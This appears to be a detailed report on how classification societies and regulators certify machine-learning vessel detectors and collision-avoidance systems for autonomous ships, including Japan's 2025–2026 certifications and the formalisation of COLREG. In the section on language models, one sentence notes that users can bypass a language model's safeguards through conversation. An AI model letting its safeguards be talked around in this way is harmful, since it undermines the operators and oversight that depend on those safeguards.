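A camera-based vessel detector is clearly within scope. For example, a camera on the foremast might feed a neural network that draws a box around each vessel it finds.

The first group of documents describes how the detector will be used. A concept of operations lists its tasks, limits and foreseeable misuses, and two further descriptions give its operational envelope and operational design domain. Bureau Veritas applies both terms to the machine-learning system, but in the Code the envelope belongs to the whole ship, so an applicant cannot simply reuse the ship's envelope for the detector. In the society's example, the design domain requires visibility above two nautical miles, but the envelope permits operation in fog. A surveyor would have to ask whether the detector may keep operating in fog with reduced performance or should stop.

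A functional analysis then splits "warn of a possible collision" into steps and marks the ones that rely on machine learning, such as finding a target in an image but not recording the image. This restores a little of the traceability that neural networks lack, since a surveyor can see which ship functions depend on the network. The applicant also grades automation from A0 (human operated) to A4 (full automation), and human oversight from H1 to H4. The surveyor learns from all this what the applicant intends and where to test, but not whether the limits are in the right place. That depends on how the detector performs close to them.

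For each risk, the applicant lists the hazard, its causes, its consequences, the layers of mitigation and, "if possible", its severity. The list does not include likelihood, so an applicant could correctly identify "small vessel missed at night" without saying whether this happens weekly or once in ten years.

The mitigation layers include alerts, fallback plans, backups, and a way for operators to halt the system at any time. The applicant should justify each layer and explain any that are missing. However, NI692 does not call for evidence that a backup network would fail on different images from the main one, so the Code's clause on independent layers is stricter here.

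Silent failures are a particular weakness. Bureau Veritas defines one as a failure "without errors, alerts, or detectable anomalies", yet its sample risk assessment offers alert mechanisms as one of two remedies. By that definition, an alert that depends on the detector cannot reveal a silent failure. The other remedy is human supervision, which requires a view of the traffic that does not depend on the detector. *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues, 2024), a report for Norway's offshore safety regulator, makes the general point that a safeguard is reliable only if something independent of the software can detect the danger and activate the safeguard.

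NI692 is much more specific about bias than the Code, which gives it a single sentence. For every bias identified, the applicant should give the metric used to find it, its causes, its consequences and the remedy. For the detector, the metric could be separate detection rates for tankers and fishing boats, but this still depends on someone thinking to count fishing boats separately.

### Data and model

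The data documents record where each dataset came from, why the developer chose it, how large it is, how it was processed and which biases it may have. In the Bureau Veritas example, the developer has 50,000 labelled images, most taken in daylight. If the concept of operations allows the detector to work at night, a surveyor can find that gap by comparing the two documents, before anyone runs a test. The comparison works only for conditions that somebody recorded, so if nobody noted the angle of the sun, the surveyor cannot tell from the file that images with low sun are missing.

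Qualified people should label the images, with cross-checks where practicable, and the training set should share no items with the other datasets. A developer can follow the second rule and still evaluate the network on images almost identical to those it trained on, because neighbouring frames from one video show the same ship in nearly the same position. A surveyor would do well to ask whether the developer separated the data by voyage.

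The model-design document covers the network's structure, the origin of any pre-trained parts, the training settings, known limitations and the version number. The version number, which is missing from the Code's model MASS Record, lets a surveyor check which network is on board. The other items show that the developer followed an orderly process, but they are little help in judging performance, because the same settings can produce a good or a bad detector depending on the training images.

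Performance is the subject of the evaluation report. For each metric, the provider explains why it is relevant, sets an acceptable score and reports the result. The society may reject the threshold, and gives a maximum error rate of 0.3 as one that it might consider insufficient. Its sample report contains these figures, which illustrate the format and are not official pass marks:

| Measure | Acceptable | Result | Lowest result |
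|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test images | 0.90 or more | 0.905 | Not given |
| Overlap between the predicted and true boxes | Mean of 0.75 or more | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy when small, deliberately misleading changes are made to the image | 0.85 or more | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on inputs unlike the training data | 0.80 or more | 0.82 | 0.76 |

Every result meets its threshold, but a surveyor should not be satisfied with this report. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct, so it combines missed vessels with false alarms. If 90 percent of the test images showed empty sea, a network that never reported a vessel would score 0.90 and pass. The overlap score measures how well a box fits, but it is unclear from the sample whether a missed vessel, which has no box, counts as zero. The three lowest results fall below the thresholds, and the sample does not include the conditions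 that produced them. It also omits the number of test images, so the surveyor cannot tell whether 0.905 is meaningfully above 0.90.

### Validation and monitoring

The deployer next validates the complete machine-learning system on data from actual use. Bureau Veritas lists seven procedures, including trials at sea, tests in each operational state and tests of the operator's ability to intervene. The sample results for intervention are convincing because the requirement is exact. Operators should be able to interrupt the system within one second, and the slowest response took 0.95 seconds. Such a test shows that the stop control works, but not whether an operator would realise in time that the detector had missed something.

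In service, the system should log its actions, the operating conditions, and how its scores compare with agreed limits. It should respond automatically if, for example, a sensor fails or a score goes outside its limits. In the sample log, which covers an hour in heavy rain, the mean error rate is 0.064, below the limit of 0.08, and confidence is at least 81 percent, above the required 80.

Error rates and confidence scores are both hard to interpret for a detector at sea. Calculating an error rate requires the correct answers, and nobody labels the images as the ship sails. The deployer could compare the camera with radar, but that would measure disagreement between two imperfect sensors. Confidence scores exist only for the vessels the network reports, so a missed boat does not lower them. The one significant event in the sample is a false collision warning that lasted thirty seconds. People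 notice false alarms, and this kind of monitoring will probably record them far more completely than misses.

### What is lost by leaving out integration

A detector that only draws boxes for an officer takes no action, so it would have automation grade A1. If a collision-avoidance program steers by the same detector's boxes and its decisions need no approval, the combination behaves like A3. NI692 includes a test of compatibility with the broader system, but no method for working out the effects of the detector's errors once another program acts on them.

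A component's score does not determine the danger to the ship. Suppose a detector misses a given vessel in one image out of ten. If the misses were independent, it would miss ten in a row only once in ten billion sequences (0.1¹⁰), and software that tracks vessels from image to image could fill the gaps. But if the vessel is a grey hull against low sun, the network may miss it in all ten images for the same reason. Two detectors could therefore have the same accuracy while one is much more dangerous. Telling them apart requires testing the camera, network, tracker and avoidance program together. NI692 gives no guidance on how many consecutive misses the ship can tolerate.

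### How DNV, York and Fraunhofer approach the problem

DNV, a Norwegian classification society, starts from the whole system. Its recommended practice *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (DNV-RP-0671, 2023) is a framework for working out the requirements of each case and showing that the system meets them. Operations Engineer's summary, *Trustworthy and responsible AI*, explains that the effect of a component's accuracy or robustness "can only be understood at the system level". *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) quotes the practice's central idea, an argument made of claims supported by evidence.

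Several companies usually build one ship's systems, so DNV divides the argument among them. *Et rammeverk for trygg bruk og kvalitetssikring av KI* (Hafver, 2025) describes how each company produces an assurance module for its own part, and how "assurance contracts" keep the modules consistent. The detector's maker might claim a certain detection rate in visibility above two miles. The maker of the avoidance program could then rely on that rate, but only in that visibility. NI692 leaves out this link. DNV also has a narrower practice for machine-learning applications, DNV-RP-0665. DNV's *Taking AI from hype to real value* describes it as a set of assurance activities and requirements.

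The University of York's method, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), produces a safety case for one learned component. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, divide the work into six stages:

1. Define the component's role, its surroundings and the system's safety requirements.
2. Translate those into requirements for the component.
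3. Justify the data.
4. Justify the training.
5. Verify the model on inputs absent from the training data.
6. Check that the component still meets the system's requirements once installed.

Each stage has a template for part of the argument. On a ship, the rule "never pass within 200 metres of another vessel" might become a requirement to detect vessels above a certain length, at a certain range, within a certain number of seconds. If verification showed that the system missed vessels at dusk, the developer would revise the requirement or collect more images, and train again. Paterson and colleagues distinguish claims about safety from claims about performance, and an accuracy of 0.905 is only a claim about performance. Most of the NI692 documents could serve as evidence in an AMLAS safety case, and the safety case would add the reasoning that connects them.

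Koch, Stach and colleagues at the Fraunhofer Center for Maritime Logistics take a third approach in *VerifAI* (2022), a study for Germany's maritime agency, the BSH. The study is unrelated to the 2019 work of the same name on simulated voyages. They propose that the authority test each component as a black box, on data that the manufacturer did not use. They deliberately leave out explanation methods because the test is meant to establish whether each component works, not how. Such an audit would not satisfy a strict reading of the Code's clause on explainability.

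Their example, which is similar to the detector above, is an imaginary camera system that must recognise 95 percent of ships and mistake fewer than 5 percent of other objects for ships. A sample table separates the two kinds of error, with 4 of 984 ships missed and 1 false alarm in 266 cases without a ship, which is much more informative than a single accuracy figure. Still, the criterion would let the system miss one ship in twenty. The design domain also covers only cargo ships in clear daylight, with the ship rolling no more than five degrees, so a missed fishing boat would not count against the system.

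The main strength of *VerifAI* is its independent test data, whereas Bureau Veritas mostly describes reviewing the applicant's own results. Independent data is also the expensive part, because the authority may have to create images. Koch and colleagues illustrate this with pictures from DALL-E 2, an image generator of the time. Synthetic images, like simulated ones, may not closely resemble the sea. The manufacturer also sees sample data beforehand and may suggest corrections, which catches misunderstandings but could steer the test towards easier images.

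| Method | What it examines | Main evidence | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| NI692 | One machine-learning system | The applicant's documents and test reports | Excluded |
| DNV-RP-0671 | The whole system that contains AI | Claims linked to evidence | Within its definition of AI |
| AMLAS | One component, starting from the system's hazards | A safety case | Outside its main concern |
| *VerifAI* | Each component with identifiable inputs and outputs | The authority's own tests | Not excluded, but the model must be frozen |

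All four tie the evidence to a stated use and call for reassessment when the system changes. None relies on a proof that the network is correct. NI692, AMLAS and *VerifAI* also include testing on data kept separate from the training data. Aviation regulators are developing a similar stage-by-stage approach called learning assurance.

Only DNV clearly includes language models, since its definition of AI covers technologies that generate content and lists chatbots as an example. According to Hafver, one risk specific to language models is that users can bypass their safeguards through conversation, because the models do not firmly separate their standing instructions from the text they receive. DNV's definition does not provide a test, so under a framework of case-specific requirements, the applicant and the assessor would still have to decide what a language model on a ship's bridge must get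 right, and how often. Markussen and colleagues add that software becomes harder to qualify, validate and maintain when identical inputs can give different results.

### Changes after approval

DNV (2023) argues that its usual certificate, valid for three to five years, does not suit AI because each new data point could invalidate it. That is true of a system that keeps learning at sea. A frozen detector's weights stay fixed after training, so the reasons to reassess it are retraining and changes in its surroundings. *VerifAI* considers only frozen models, while Bureau Veritas also allows continuous learning under the supervision of a qualified expert.

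#### Retraining

Under NI692, every update should go through each stage of the life cycle again, with new evaluation and validation reports. An update needs new approval only if it affects the operational context, meaning the concept of operations, the envelope or the design domain. The society may also call for a reassessment of risk, bias and impact if the sensitivity of the data, the complexity of the system or the operating environment changes, if there are new regulations, or if performance falls significantly.

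In the sample maintenance report, the developer retrains the detector to find small vessels better at night and in moderate fog. If the approved documents already allowed operation at night and in fog, the retraining would arguably need no new approval. The repeated evaluation is still an improvement on the Code's survey clause, which does not mention detection performance. Its value depends on how the results are broken down, because average accuracy can rise while the detector gets worse at finding kayaks.

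*VerifAI* gives the authority more control. When it grants approval, the authority sets the conditions that would require a new audit. It also examines software changes to decide whether a simplified check is enough. Replacing the camera would trigger a new audit. Extending the detector to buoys would too, and the new network would have to pass the audit for ships again as well as for buoys.

#### Drift

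A frozen detector can also get worse because the world changes, which engineers call drift. The mix of inputs may shift, as when a ship moves from the North Sea to waters full of wooden fishing boats. The relation between the image and the right answer may change, or people may revise what counts as right, for example by deciding that uncrewed survey boats are vessels. Software can detect some shifts in the inputs by tracking brightness or the size of the boxes, but engineers need new labelled images to find out whether the answers have become worse.

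Bureau Veritas expects the deployer to monitor drift and to specify how often reassessment will take place and what will trigger it. "Significant performance degradation" has no numerical threshold, so the applicant and the society should agree on one before the ship sails. *VerifAI* adds re-audits at fixed dates, which do not rely on anyone noticing a problem.

#### A language model updated by its supplier

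None of these procedures works if the owner does not know that the model has changed. DNV calls for assurance at least as often as the system changes, and DNV (2026) repeats that a one-time check is insufficient. Outsiders cannot confirm a hosted model's version. An owner might run a fixed set of test questions every day, but that would catch only changes large enough to alter the answers to those questions. Under *VerifAI*'s rule, a hosted model that its supplier can alter would not qualify. A downloaded copy with fixed weights and repeatable settings might qualify, and any replacement of the weights would then be visible and would trigger a new test. A change in the standing instructions would also require a new test, since it can alter the answers just as much.

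### The EU AI Act and marine equipment

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, data governance, logging and human oversight. Bureau Veritas asks applicants to state their system's risk class under the Act in the concept of operations, and labels its own navigation example high risk. Ships face less direct regulation than that label suggests.

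Marine equipment on EU-flagged ships comes under a separate law, the Marine Equipment Directive (2014/90/EU). The AI Act lists that directive in section B of its Annex I, and article 2(2) exempts high-risk systems in products under section B from most of the Act. Instead, article 105 amends the directive to require the European Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it sets technical specifications and testing standards for marine equipment, where AI serves as a safety component. The requirements therefore reach manufacturers through marine equipment standards rather than directly from the Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, but a delay would not change how they apply to marine equipment.

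The camera detector may fall outside the directive, in which case it would probably not count as high risk by that route either. The directive applies to equipment for which international conventions require the flag state's approval. *VerifAI* found in 2022 that the rules implementing it had no category for AI-based systems and that IMO had no performance standard for cameras. It also concluded that none of the directive's existing assessment procedures could test a learned component, and proposed a new one, module K. A mandatory MASS Code could bring such detectors under the directive if it made them subject to approval. Bureau Veritas' *Maritime Machine Learning Systems* describes the Act as giving the industry only limited clarity, with considerable gaps.

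The Act does regulate language models in another way. Companies that supply general-purpose models in the EU must publish a summary of their training data and give technical information to businesses that build on the models. A shipowner's software supplier could put that information in a certification file, where it would help fill the data section that NI692 expects for other systems. However, a summary of training data is poor evidence of how a model will behave on a ship's bridge.

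## The autonomous ships that Japan has certified

Japan certified autonomous ships before the IMO had adopted the MASS Code. Between December 2025 and March 2026, its Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism (MLIT) certified four ships: a passenger ferry, a ro-ro ship (which trucks drive on and off) and two container ships. All four belong to MEGURI2040, a programme launched in 2020 by the Nippon Foundation because Japan's coastal shipping is short of crew. The foundation is also the programme's main funder. According to NYK's *MEGURI2040 Fully Autonomous Ship Program*, the current stage involves 53 companies and about 10 billion yen.

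The certificates cover only partial autonomy. The collision-avoidance software had to pass detailed simulations, but these assumed perfect sensors. Crews also kept several of the lookout tasks that would be hardest to certify if a machine-learning component performed them.

### Inspection in four steps

MLIT set up an advisory committee in June 2024 and, a year later, issued an ordinance and detailed inspection methods based on the committee's work. MLIT's *自動運航船の安全基準及び検査方法*, the committee paper on safety standards and inspection, defines an autonomous navigation system as one that handles perception, judgement and control from start to finish. The system must recognise its surroundings, avoid collisions and groundings, follow the planned route, hand tasks smoothly to the crew, raise alarms and record its own operation.

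The ministry required systems to have certain functions but set no performance figures, because the technology was immature and the international rules were still under discussion. A system must be able to monitor everything needed for safe navigation, but the paper sets no limit on the share of boats a system may miss.

Midorikawa (2026), in *Outline of the survey method for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)*, describes four steps:

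1. At the design stage, the applicant submits a concept of operations, an operational design domain, a risk assessment and safety management documents. Simulations test the main functions.
2. Before installation, inspectors check how each piece of equipment performs and whether the pieces work together.
3. On board, they check the system's documents again, along with the risk assessment if anything has changed.
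4. In operation, they examine the system in actual sea areas.

After step 3, the ship gets a certificate as an "initial MASS", on which people take part in every task of the navigation system. MLIT's *自動運航システム等の検査の方法（案）*, the draft method submitted to the committee, is stricter and requires the crew to perform all the tasks themselves. The ship gets the full certificate after passing step 4. According to NYK, the crew can then run it as an autonomous ship without the developers on board.

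The ferry Olympia Dream Seto was the first to complete the process. It is about 66 metres long, carries up to 500 passengers and crosses the Seto Inland Sea, which is crowded with ships, islands and reefs. It passed two inspections, in July and on 5 December 2025, and entered commercial service on 11 December, according to the Nippon Foundation's *World’s 1st Automated Passenger Ferry (MASS) Enters Commercial Service*. The MASS Code did not yet exist, and it would have been little help to the inspectors because it excludes passenger ships.

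After certification, the master or owner must promptly report any defect that anyone finds in the navigation system, and the ministry may investigate. This should reveal many malfunctions, but probably few silent failures.

### How experts judged the collision-avoidance software

The planner is the part of the system that works out a route around other traffic. *Evaluation Method for Collision and Grounding Avoidance System (Planner)* (Kokubun, 2026) describes how the Japan Ship Technology Research Association organised its assessment. A simulator gives the planner complete and accurate data about nearby ships and runs each encounter faster than real time. The assessment includes 84 basic encounters in open sea, 17 with one other ship and 67 with two. Further scenarios add shallows, fishing boats, shipping lanes or a ship that moves unexpectedly, and others are based on the intended route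 or past accidents.

Each run produces track plots, an animation and 13 metrics, such as the closest distance to the other ship and the maximum rate of turn. Experts then decide together whether the planner passes. They need ship-handling experience in the relevant waters and a further qualification, for example as a pilot or a marine accident investigator. If they are still unsure after watching the animation, they watch the encounter from a simulated bridge.

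A planner fails if it breaks the regulations or makes an unacceptably dangerous manoeuvre. Examples of such manoeuvres are crossing directly behind a fishing vessel that may be trawling, and avoiding one ship but leaving too little room to avoid the next.

Expert judgement suits rules that rely on good seamanship, because a captain can recognise a bad manoeuvre without a formula for it. But it is harder to reproduce than a numerical threshold, and one developer commented that experts should not give differing opinions on the same results. Kokubun expects that experts' accumulated verdicts will eventually allow automatic assessment, starting with encounters between two ships, though someone would then have to validate the automatic assessor too.

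All eight planners on the four ships passed the evaluation. Midorikawa places this evaluation in step 1, but Kokubun's schedule runs from August 2025 to March 2026, so the ferry's planners apparently passed after its first inspection in July. The order matters less because people still took part in every task until December.

The assumption of perfect sensor data is a bigger limitation. It ensures that any bad manoeuvre in the test comes from the planner's own logic, but at sea, a planner that handles all 84 encounters correctly will still not avoid a fishing boat that no sensor reports. MLIT has applicants test situational awareness separately, in simulation or on real equipment, and examines the combined system in later steps. Neither Midorikawa nor Kokubun gives a figure for how many missed or late detections the planner can tolerate.

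### Estimating the remaining risk

The risk assessment could in principle fill that gap, because it estimates how often each hazard occurs and how bad the result would be. *Methods and Concepts for Risk Assessment of Autonomous Ships* (Itoh, 2026) works through a case in which the crew make a mistake while taking over manually in an emergency at the berth. Severity scores 2 and a frequency of once per ship-year scores 6. At the total of 8, the applicant must reduce the risk. Adding crew training lowers the frequency to once in ten ship-years, which scores 5. At the new total of 7, further reduction should still be considered.

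The procedure makes people write down their assumptions so that a reviewer can challenge each one. But the tenfold improvement attributed to training in this example isn't based on any measurement. Itoh herself warns against overestimating the effect of such safeguards. A detector's miss rate would need the same kind of estimate, which would be no more reliable than the tests used to produce it.

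Japan Ship Technology Research Association's *MEGURI2040に係る安全性評価 2024年度成果報告書 概要版* (2025) also lists a task for the following year, which was to show that the ferry's risk as an autonomous ship was equal to its risk as a conventional one. The MASS Code later adopted a similar standard, which is equally hard to measure.

### What the ships' crews still do

The four ships differ in how much of the lookout they automate. The camera column below follows MLIT's *実証運航船４隻の比較*, a comparison the ministry prepared before the new equipment was installed, so the final equipment may differ.

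| Ship | Route | Passed as autonomous ship | Cameras planned for the navigation system | Planners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympia Dream Seto (ferry) | Shin-Okayama to Shodoshima | 5 December 2025 | None; people do this task | 3 |
| Genbu (container ship) | Kobe to Tokyo, with stops | January 2026 | All round | 2 |
| Hokuren Maru No. 2 (ro-ro ship) | Kushiro to Hitachi | 9 February 2026 | All round | 1 |
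| Mikage (container ship) | Kobe to Nagoya | 25 March 2026 | 180 degrees | 2 |

Under the plan for all four ships, people would identify other vessels' lights, shapes and light signals, and listen for sound signals and radio calls. Lights and shapes can show that a vessel is fishing or cannot manoeuvre, and this affects which vessel must keep clear. On the ferry, the system would also follow its planned route only under human supervision.

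The inspection of a system does not cover tasks given to people. According to MLIT's *第4回安全基準・検査WG（議事概要）* (2025), the minutes of a meeting of the ministry's working group, a member asked whether inspectors would check the ability to watch for drifting objects. Officials answered that they would if the system had that function, but not if people were to keep watch for debris. This approach is sensible for an early system, but it means that two ships with the same certificate may have passed quite different tests.

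#### Level 4 or level 2

The Nippon Foundation describes the ships as equivalent to Level 4 on the scale for self-driving cars, where a vehicle needs no human intervention in a given area under certain conditions. ClassNK, the Japanese classification society, uses its own scale and places Genbu at level 2. In Genbu's notation, AUTO-Nav2(All), "Nav" stands for navigation, "All" covers every phase from berth to berth, and "2" means conditional autonomy with people monitoring the system (ClassNK, 2026). On this scale, human intervention becomes basically unnecessary only at level 3.

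The two descriptions conflict less than they seem to. *DFFAS+ 概要説明*, a project description by the consortium of companies developing the system, explains that a car reaches Level 4 through its system alone, whereas a ship also depends on how people operate it. The ship switches between full autonomy, monitored operation and manual steering as conditions change. Project director Satoru Kuwahara says in NYK's account that the bridge may be empty at times, but the crew stay on board, ready to step in when traffic is heavy or the system becomes less stable.

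The crew must be able to override the system at any time, and the system must allow a prompt handover if the ship leaves the system's operational design domain. The consortium hopes that coastal cargo ships of 749 gross tons or more will eventually need only one officer per watch instead of the current two, but the certificates do not establish that one is enough. Genbu's level 2 notation gives certifiers elsewhere evidence about a navigation system monitored by a crew, but much weaker evidence about the same system without that monitoring.

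#### What ClassNK examined

ClassNK first published guidelines for autonomous ships in 2020 and later added detailed requirements for navigation systems. *Overview of Inspections Conducted by ClassNK in the MEGURI2040* (Yamada, 2026) describes a review that runs from the concept of operations through software tests to a sea trial. Surveyors attend the factory test, the onboard test and the sea trial. The company that integrates the system must also submit documents on software version control.

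Hokuren Maru No. 2 received ClassNK's certification on 27 January 2026 and passed the ministry's inspection on 9 February. The Nippon Foundation's *Japan’s 1st RORO Autonomous Vessel Certification* calls it the second ship with the notation, after Genbu. ClassNK must therefore have granted Genbu's notation more than two months before announcing it on 3 April. The foundation also says that owners in practice need classification to get hull insurance and bank finance. This gives them a strong reason to satisfy ClassNK as well as the government.

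### Where the learned components are

At least some of the ships very probably carry learned components. The DFFAS+ Consortium lists 360-degree image recognition among the functions of the newly built container ship that became Genbu, and such software is now nearly always a neural network. NYK also mentions "image recognition technology powered by AI" in a system developed under MEGURI2040, though it is describing the version for one of its own car carriers. The ferry was the first ship that Japan certified as autonomous, and if its builders kept to the plan, no camera detector feeds its navigation system.

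The planner the consortium describes looks more like conventional optimisation. It scores each combination of course and speed by how much a mariner would like it, subtracts the collision risk, and picks the highest result. With no other traffic, keeping the present course and speed scores highest. If a ship is crossing from ahead on the right, the risk lowers that score, and the planner might turn the ship 20 degrees to the right at the same speed. The scores represent mariners' know-how, but the consortium does not explain whether people set them by hand or fitted them to recorded voyages. Either way, an expert could examine them far more easily than the weights of a neural network. Other companies supplied some of the planners, and theirs may work differently.

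ClassNK's procedure for novel technology is to confirm what the equipment is and what it is meant to do, identify what is new about it and how it could fail, and then decide which tests it needs. A camera network could go through this procedure like any other new equipment. Yamada and Midorikawa do not mention separate requirements for training data, for images unlike those used in training, or for retraining. They appear to treat a learned detector as one more part of the situational awareness function. Bureau Veritas asks for much more information about the data than the Japanese scheme, which goes further in testing the assembled ship.

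### What a 96 percent operating rate means

The Maritime Executive's *Japan Certifies Its First RoRo with Autonomous Navigation* (2026) reports the best-known performance figure, an average operating rate of 96 percent for Hokuren Maru No. 2 in its first tests, in October 2023. Crew members continued their normal navigation tasks during those tests, and the figure covers only the waters within the design domain, as Riviera explains. The developers later improved the system and added automatic speed control in 2025, so the figure is for an earlier version than the one that passed inspection.

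In an earlier MEGURI2040 trial, in February 2022, the container ship Suzaku sailed from Tokyo to the waters off Tsu-Matsusaka in 20 hours and 10 minutes. The autonomous system ran for 19 hours and 39 minutes, or 97.4 percent of the voyage. On the return voyage, the rate was 99.7 percent. These rates cover the whole voyage, so they are not directly comparable with the 96 percent, which excludes any time spent outside the design domain.

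An operating rate measures availability. It helps an owner judge how much work the system could take over, and a very low rate would suggest that the system is not ready. But the system counts as operating even when it fails to detect a boat. The rate for Suzaku's outward voyage would also be the same whether the missing 31 minutes were a routine restart or the most dangerous part of the trip.

A higher rate can even be a bad sign, because a cautious system that hands over to the crew whenever its sensors disagree will score lower than one that carries on despite the disagreement. To judge safety, a certifier would need to know why each interruption happened, how often the crew corrected the system while it was running, and how many vessels it detected late or not at all. A few voyages, even without a failure, would be far too few to show that the failure rate is low.

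### Data from commercial service

The four ships could now supply some of this information. At the March 2026 press announcement, the ministry's administrative vice-minister said the ministry would analyse their data as it prepares for full commercial use by around 2030, according to The Nippon Foundation's *World's 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels*. The president of the All Japan Seamen's Union welcomed the ships at the same event and hoped they would reduce crews' workloads and make life on board more rewarding.

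A survey using actual autonomous ships has examined how crews' workloads change. The ministry's advisory committee scheduled an interim report on the question for 5 August 2026, according to MLIT's *第６回「自動運航船検討会」を開催します* (2026). Workload also matters for safety because the present certificates rely on people being alert enough to take over. If monitoring the system is tiring or dull, the crew may be slower to notice its mistakes, even if they have less work to do.

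## Turning the collision regulations into rules that can be audited

The experts who assessed Japan's collision-avoidance planners could judge seamanship case by case, but a ship in service encounters far more traffic than any panel could assess. Several research groups are therefore writing COLREG in formal logic, so that a program can apply the rules and record which one it used. An auditor can then check the record, even if a neural network planned the manoeuvre. But to write the logic, programmers have to settle questions that the regulations leave to mariners and judges.

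### What the rules leave open

Engineers complain, for example in *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* (2022), that the 41 rules lack measurable quantities. These are the ones that matter most here (starboard is a ship's right-hand side and port its left):

| Rule | Requirement | What a programmer has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Take the precautions of ordinary seamanship; depart from the rules if necessary to avoid immediate danger | What seamanship adds, and when danger is immediate |
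| 5 | Keep a proper look-out by sight, hearing and all other available means | Which sensors are enough |
| 7 | Determine whether there is a risk of collision; if in doubt, assume there is | How far a bearing may drift before it "appreciably" changes |
| 8 | Act in ample time, with changes large enough for the other ship to notice | How many minutes and degrees |
| 9 | Keep to the starboard side of a narrow channel | When an approaching ship comes under the rule |
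| 13 | An overtaking ship keeps clear | Little, because the rule defines the sector exactly |
| 14 | Ships meeting head-on both turn to starboard | How close to opposite their courses must be |
| 15 | In a crossing, the ship with the other on its starboard side keeps clear and, if it can, avoids crossing ahead | Where head-on ends and crossing begins |
| 16 | The give-way ship takes early and substantial action | What counts as early and as substantial |
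| 17 | The stand-on ship keeps its course and speed, but may act if the other ship does not, and must act once the other can no longer prevent a collision alone | When each of those moments has come |

Rules 13 to 17 apply only to ships in sight of one another, so the program has to determine whether the other ship is visible or only on radar. Rule 2, which permits a ship to depart from the rules in an emergency, is the hardest to encode. If the program omits this exception, the ship may hold its course into a collision, but if the exception is defined too loosely, almost any breach can be classified as an emergency departure.

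### A crossing encounter with numbers

Own ship, the mariners' term for the ship they are on, is heading north at 12 knots. Another engine-driven ship, 4 nautical miles away on a bearing of 045° (north-east), is heading west at 12 knots. Navigators assess this situation by the closest point of approach (CPA), which is the smallest distance between the ships if neither changes course or speed, and the time until then (TCPA). *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) uses thresholds on both to decide which ships its planner has to avoid.

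Put own ship at the origin, with the first coordinate pointing east and the second north. The other ship is at **r** = (2.83, 2.83), because 4 × sin 45° is 2.83. Its velocity relative to own ship is **w** = (−12, 0) − (0, 12) = (−12, −12). Then:

- TCPA = −(**r** · **w**) / (**w** · **w**) = 67.9 / 288 = 0.236 hours, or about 14 minutes
- CPA = |**r** + 0.236 **w**| = 0

Both ships will reach the same point, 2.83 miles north of own ship's present position, at the same moment. Until then the bearing stays at 045° while the range shrinks, and under rule 7 a steady bearing on an approaching ship always counts as a risk of collision.

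From the other ship, own ship appears 45° to the left of the bow, a relative bearing of 315°. Own ship would be overtaking only if that bearing were between 112.5° and 247.5°, which is more than 22.5° behind the other ship's beam. The courses differ by 90°, so the ships are not meeting head-on either, and the encounter is a crossing. Own ship has the other on its starboard side, so it must give way and the other ship must stand on.

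If own ship turns 30° to starboard at once, it will pass about 1.0 mile from the other ship, behind its stern. (This ignores the time the turn takes.) A 30° turn to port would give the same distance but take own ship across the other's bow, so rule 15, rather than the geometry, determines the direction here. If own ship waits ten minutes, the range falls to 1.17 miles and the same starboard turn gives a passing distance of only 0.3 miles. A later turn therefore has to be larger, so any fixed pair of numbers for "early" and "substantial" will be too strict in some encounters and too lax in others.

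#### The log entry

The MASS Code calls for a complete record of automated decisions where applicable, but has no format for one. An auditor of this encounter would need roughly the following:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time and versions | 14:02; versions of the planner, the rule set and the detector's weights |
| Own ship | Course 000°, 12.0 knots, engine-driven, free to manoeuvre |
| Other ship | Range 4.0 miles, bearing 045°, course 270°, 12.0 knots, with error margins; engine-driven, not fishing; seen by camera and radar |
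| Surroundings | Ships in sight of each other, open water, no third ship nearby |
| Risk of collision | Yes: bearing 045° at 13:56, 13:59 and 14:02, at 5.7, 4.8 and 4.0 miles; predicted CPA 0 at 14:16 |
| Rules rejected | 9 (no channel); 13 (relative bearing 315°); 14 (courses 90° apart); 18 (neither ship has special status) |
| Rules applied | 15 and 16: own ship gives way |
| Action | Turn 30° to starboard now; predicted CPA 1.0 mile at 14:13, passing astern |
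| Alternatives | Turn to port: crosses ahead. Slow to 6 knots: CPA 1.3 miles, but harder for the other ship to notice |
| Outcome | Measured CPA, any override, and the time when the other ship was past and clear |

Zhang and colleagues recommend that AI systems show their decisions, their reasoning and the alternative actions. Logging the inputs and versions lets an auditor rerun the decision. The log should also include the rules the system rejected, because most disputes will be about them. For example, if the other ship was to port and was in fact fishing, own ship would have to keep clear under rule 18 instead of keeping its course and speed.

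The planner should write the entry from the values it used, because an account that a language model wrote afterwards might not match the decision.

### Ever Smart and Alexandra 1

Two rules can also seem to apply at once, as they did outside the port of Jebel Ali in the United Arab Emirates on the night of 11 February 2015. The container ship Ever Smart was leaving through a narrow channel. The tanker Alexandra 1 was waiting near the entrance for a pilot, moving at about 2 knots on a wandering course. The ships were in sight of each other on a nearly constant bearing for 23 minutes before they collided. Alexandra 1 had Ever Smart on its starboard side, so under the crossing rules it should have kept clear.

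England's High Court and Court of Appeal both held that the crossing rules did not apply, because the narrow-channel rule displaced them and because Alexandra 1 was not on a steady enough course. The UK Supreme Court overturned both points in 2021. Its judgment, *Evergreen Marine (UK) Limited (Appellant) v Nautical Challenge Ltd (Respondent)* (Briggs and Hamblen, 2021), explains that two ships can approach each other on a steady bearing without either holding a steady course, and that the steady bearing creates the risk.

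The Supreme Court held that a ship waiting to enter a narrow channel is still under the crossing rules. The narrow-channel rule takes over only once the ship is shaping its course for the starboard side of the entrance. According to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *The Supreme Court overturns earlier judgments on the Ever Smart*, observers should judge this from the ship's course and speed, and an intention to enter is not enough. This helps programmers because sensors can measure both.

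The case went back to the High Court, which changed the division of liability from 80:20 to 70:30. Ever Smart still bore the larger share because it had no look-out and breached the narrow-channel rule (EGA Legal, *Nautical Challenge Ltd v Evergreen Marine (UK) Ltd*).

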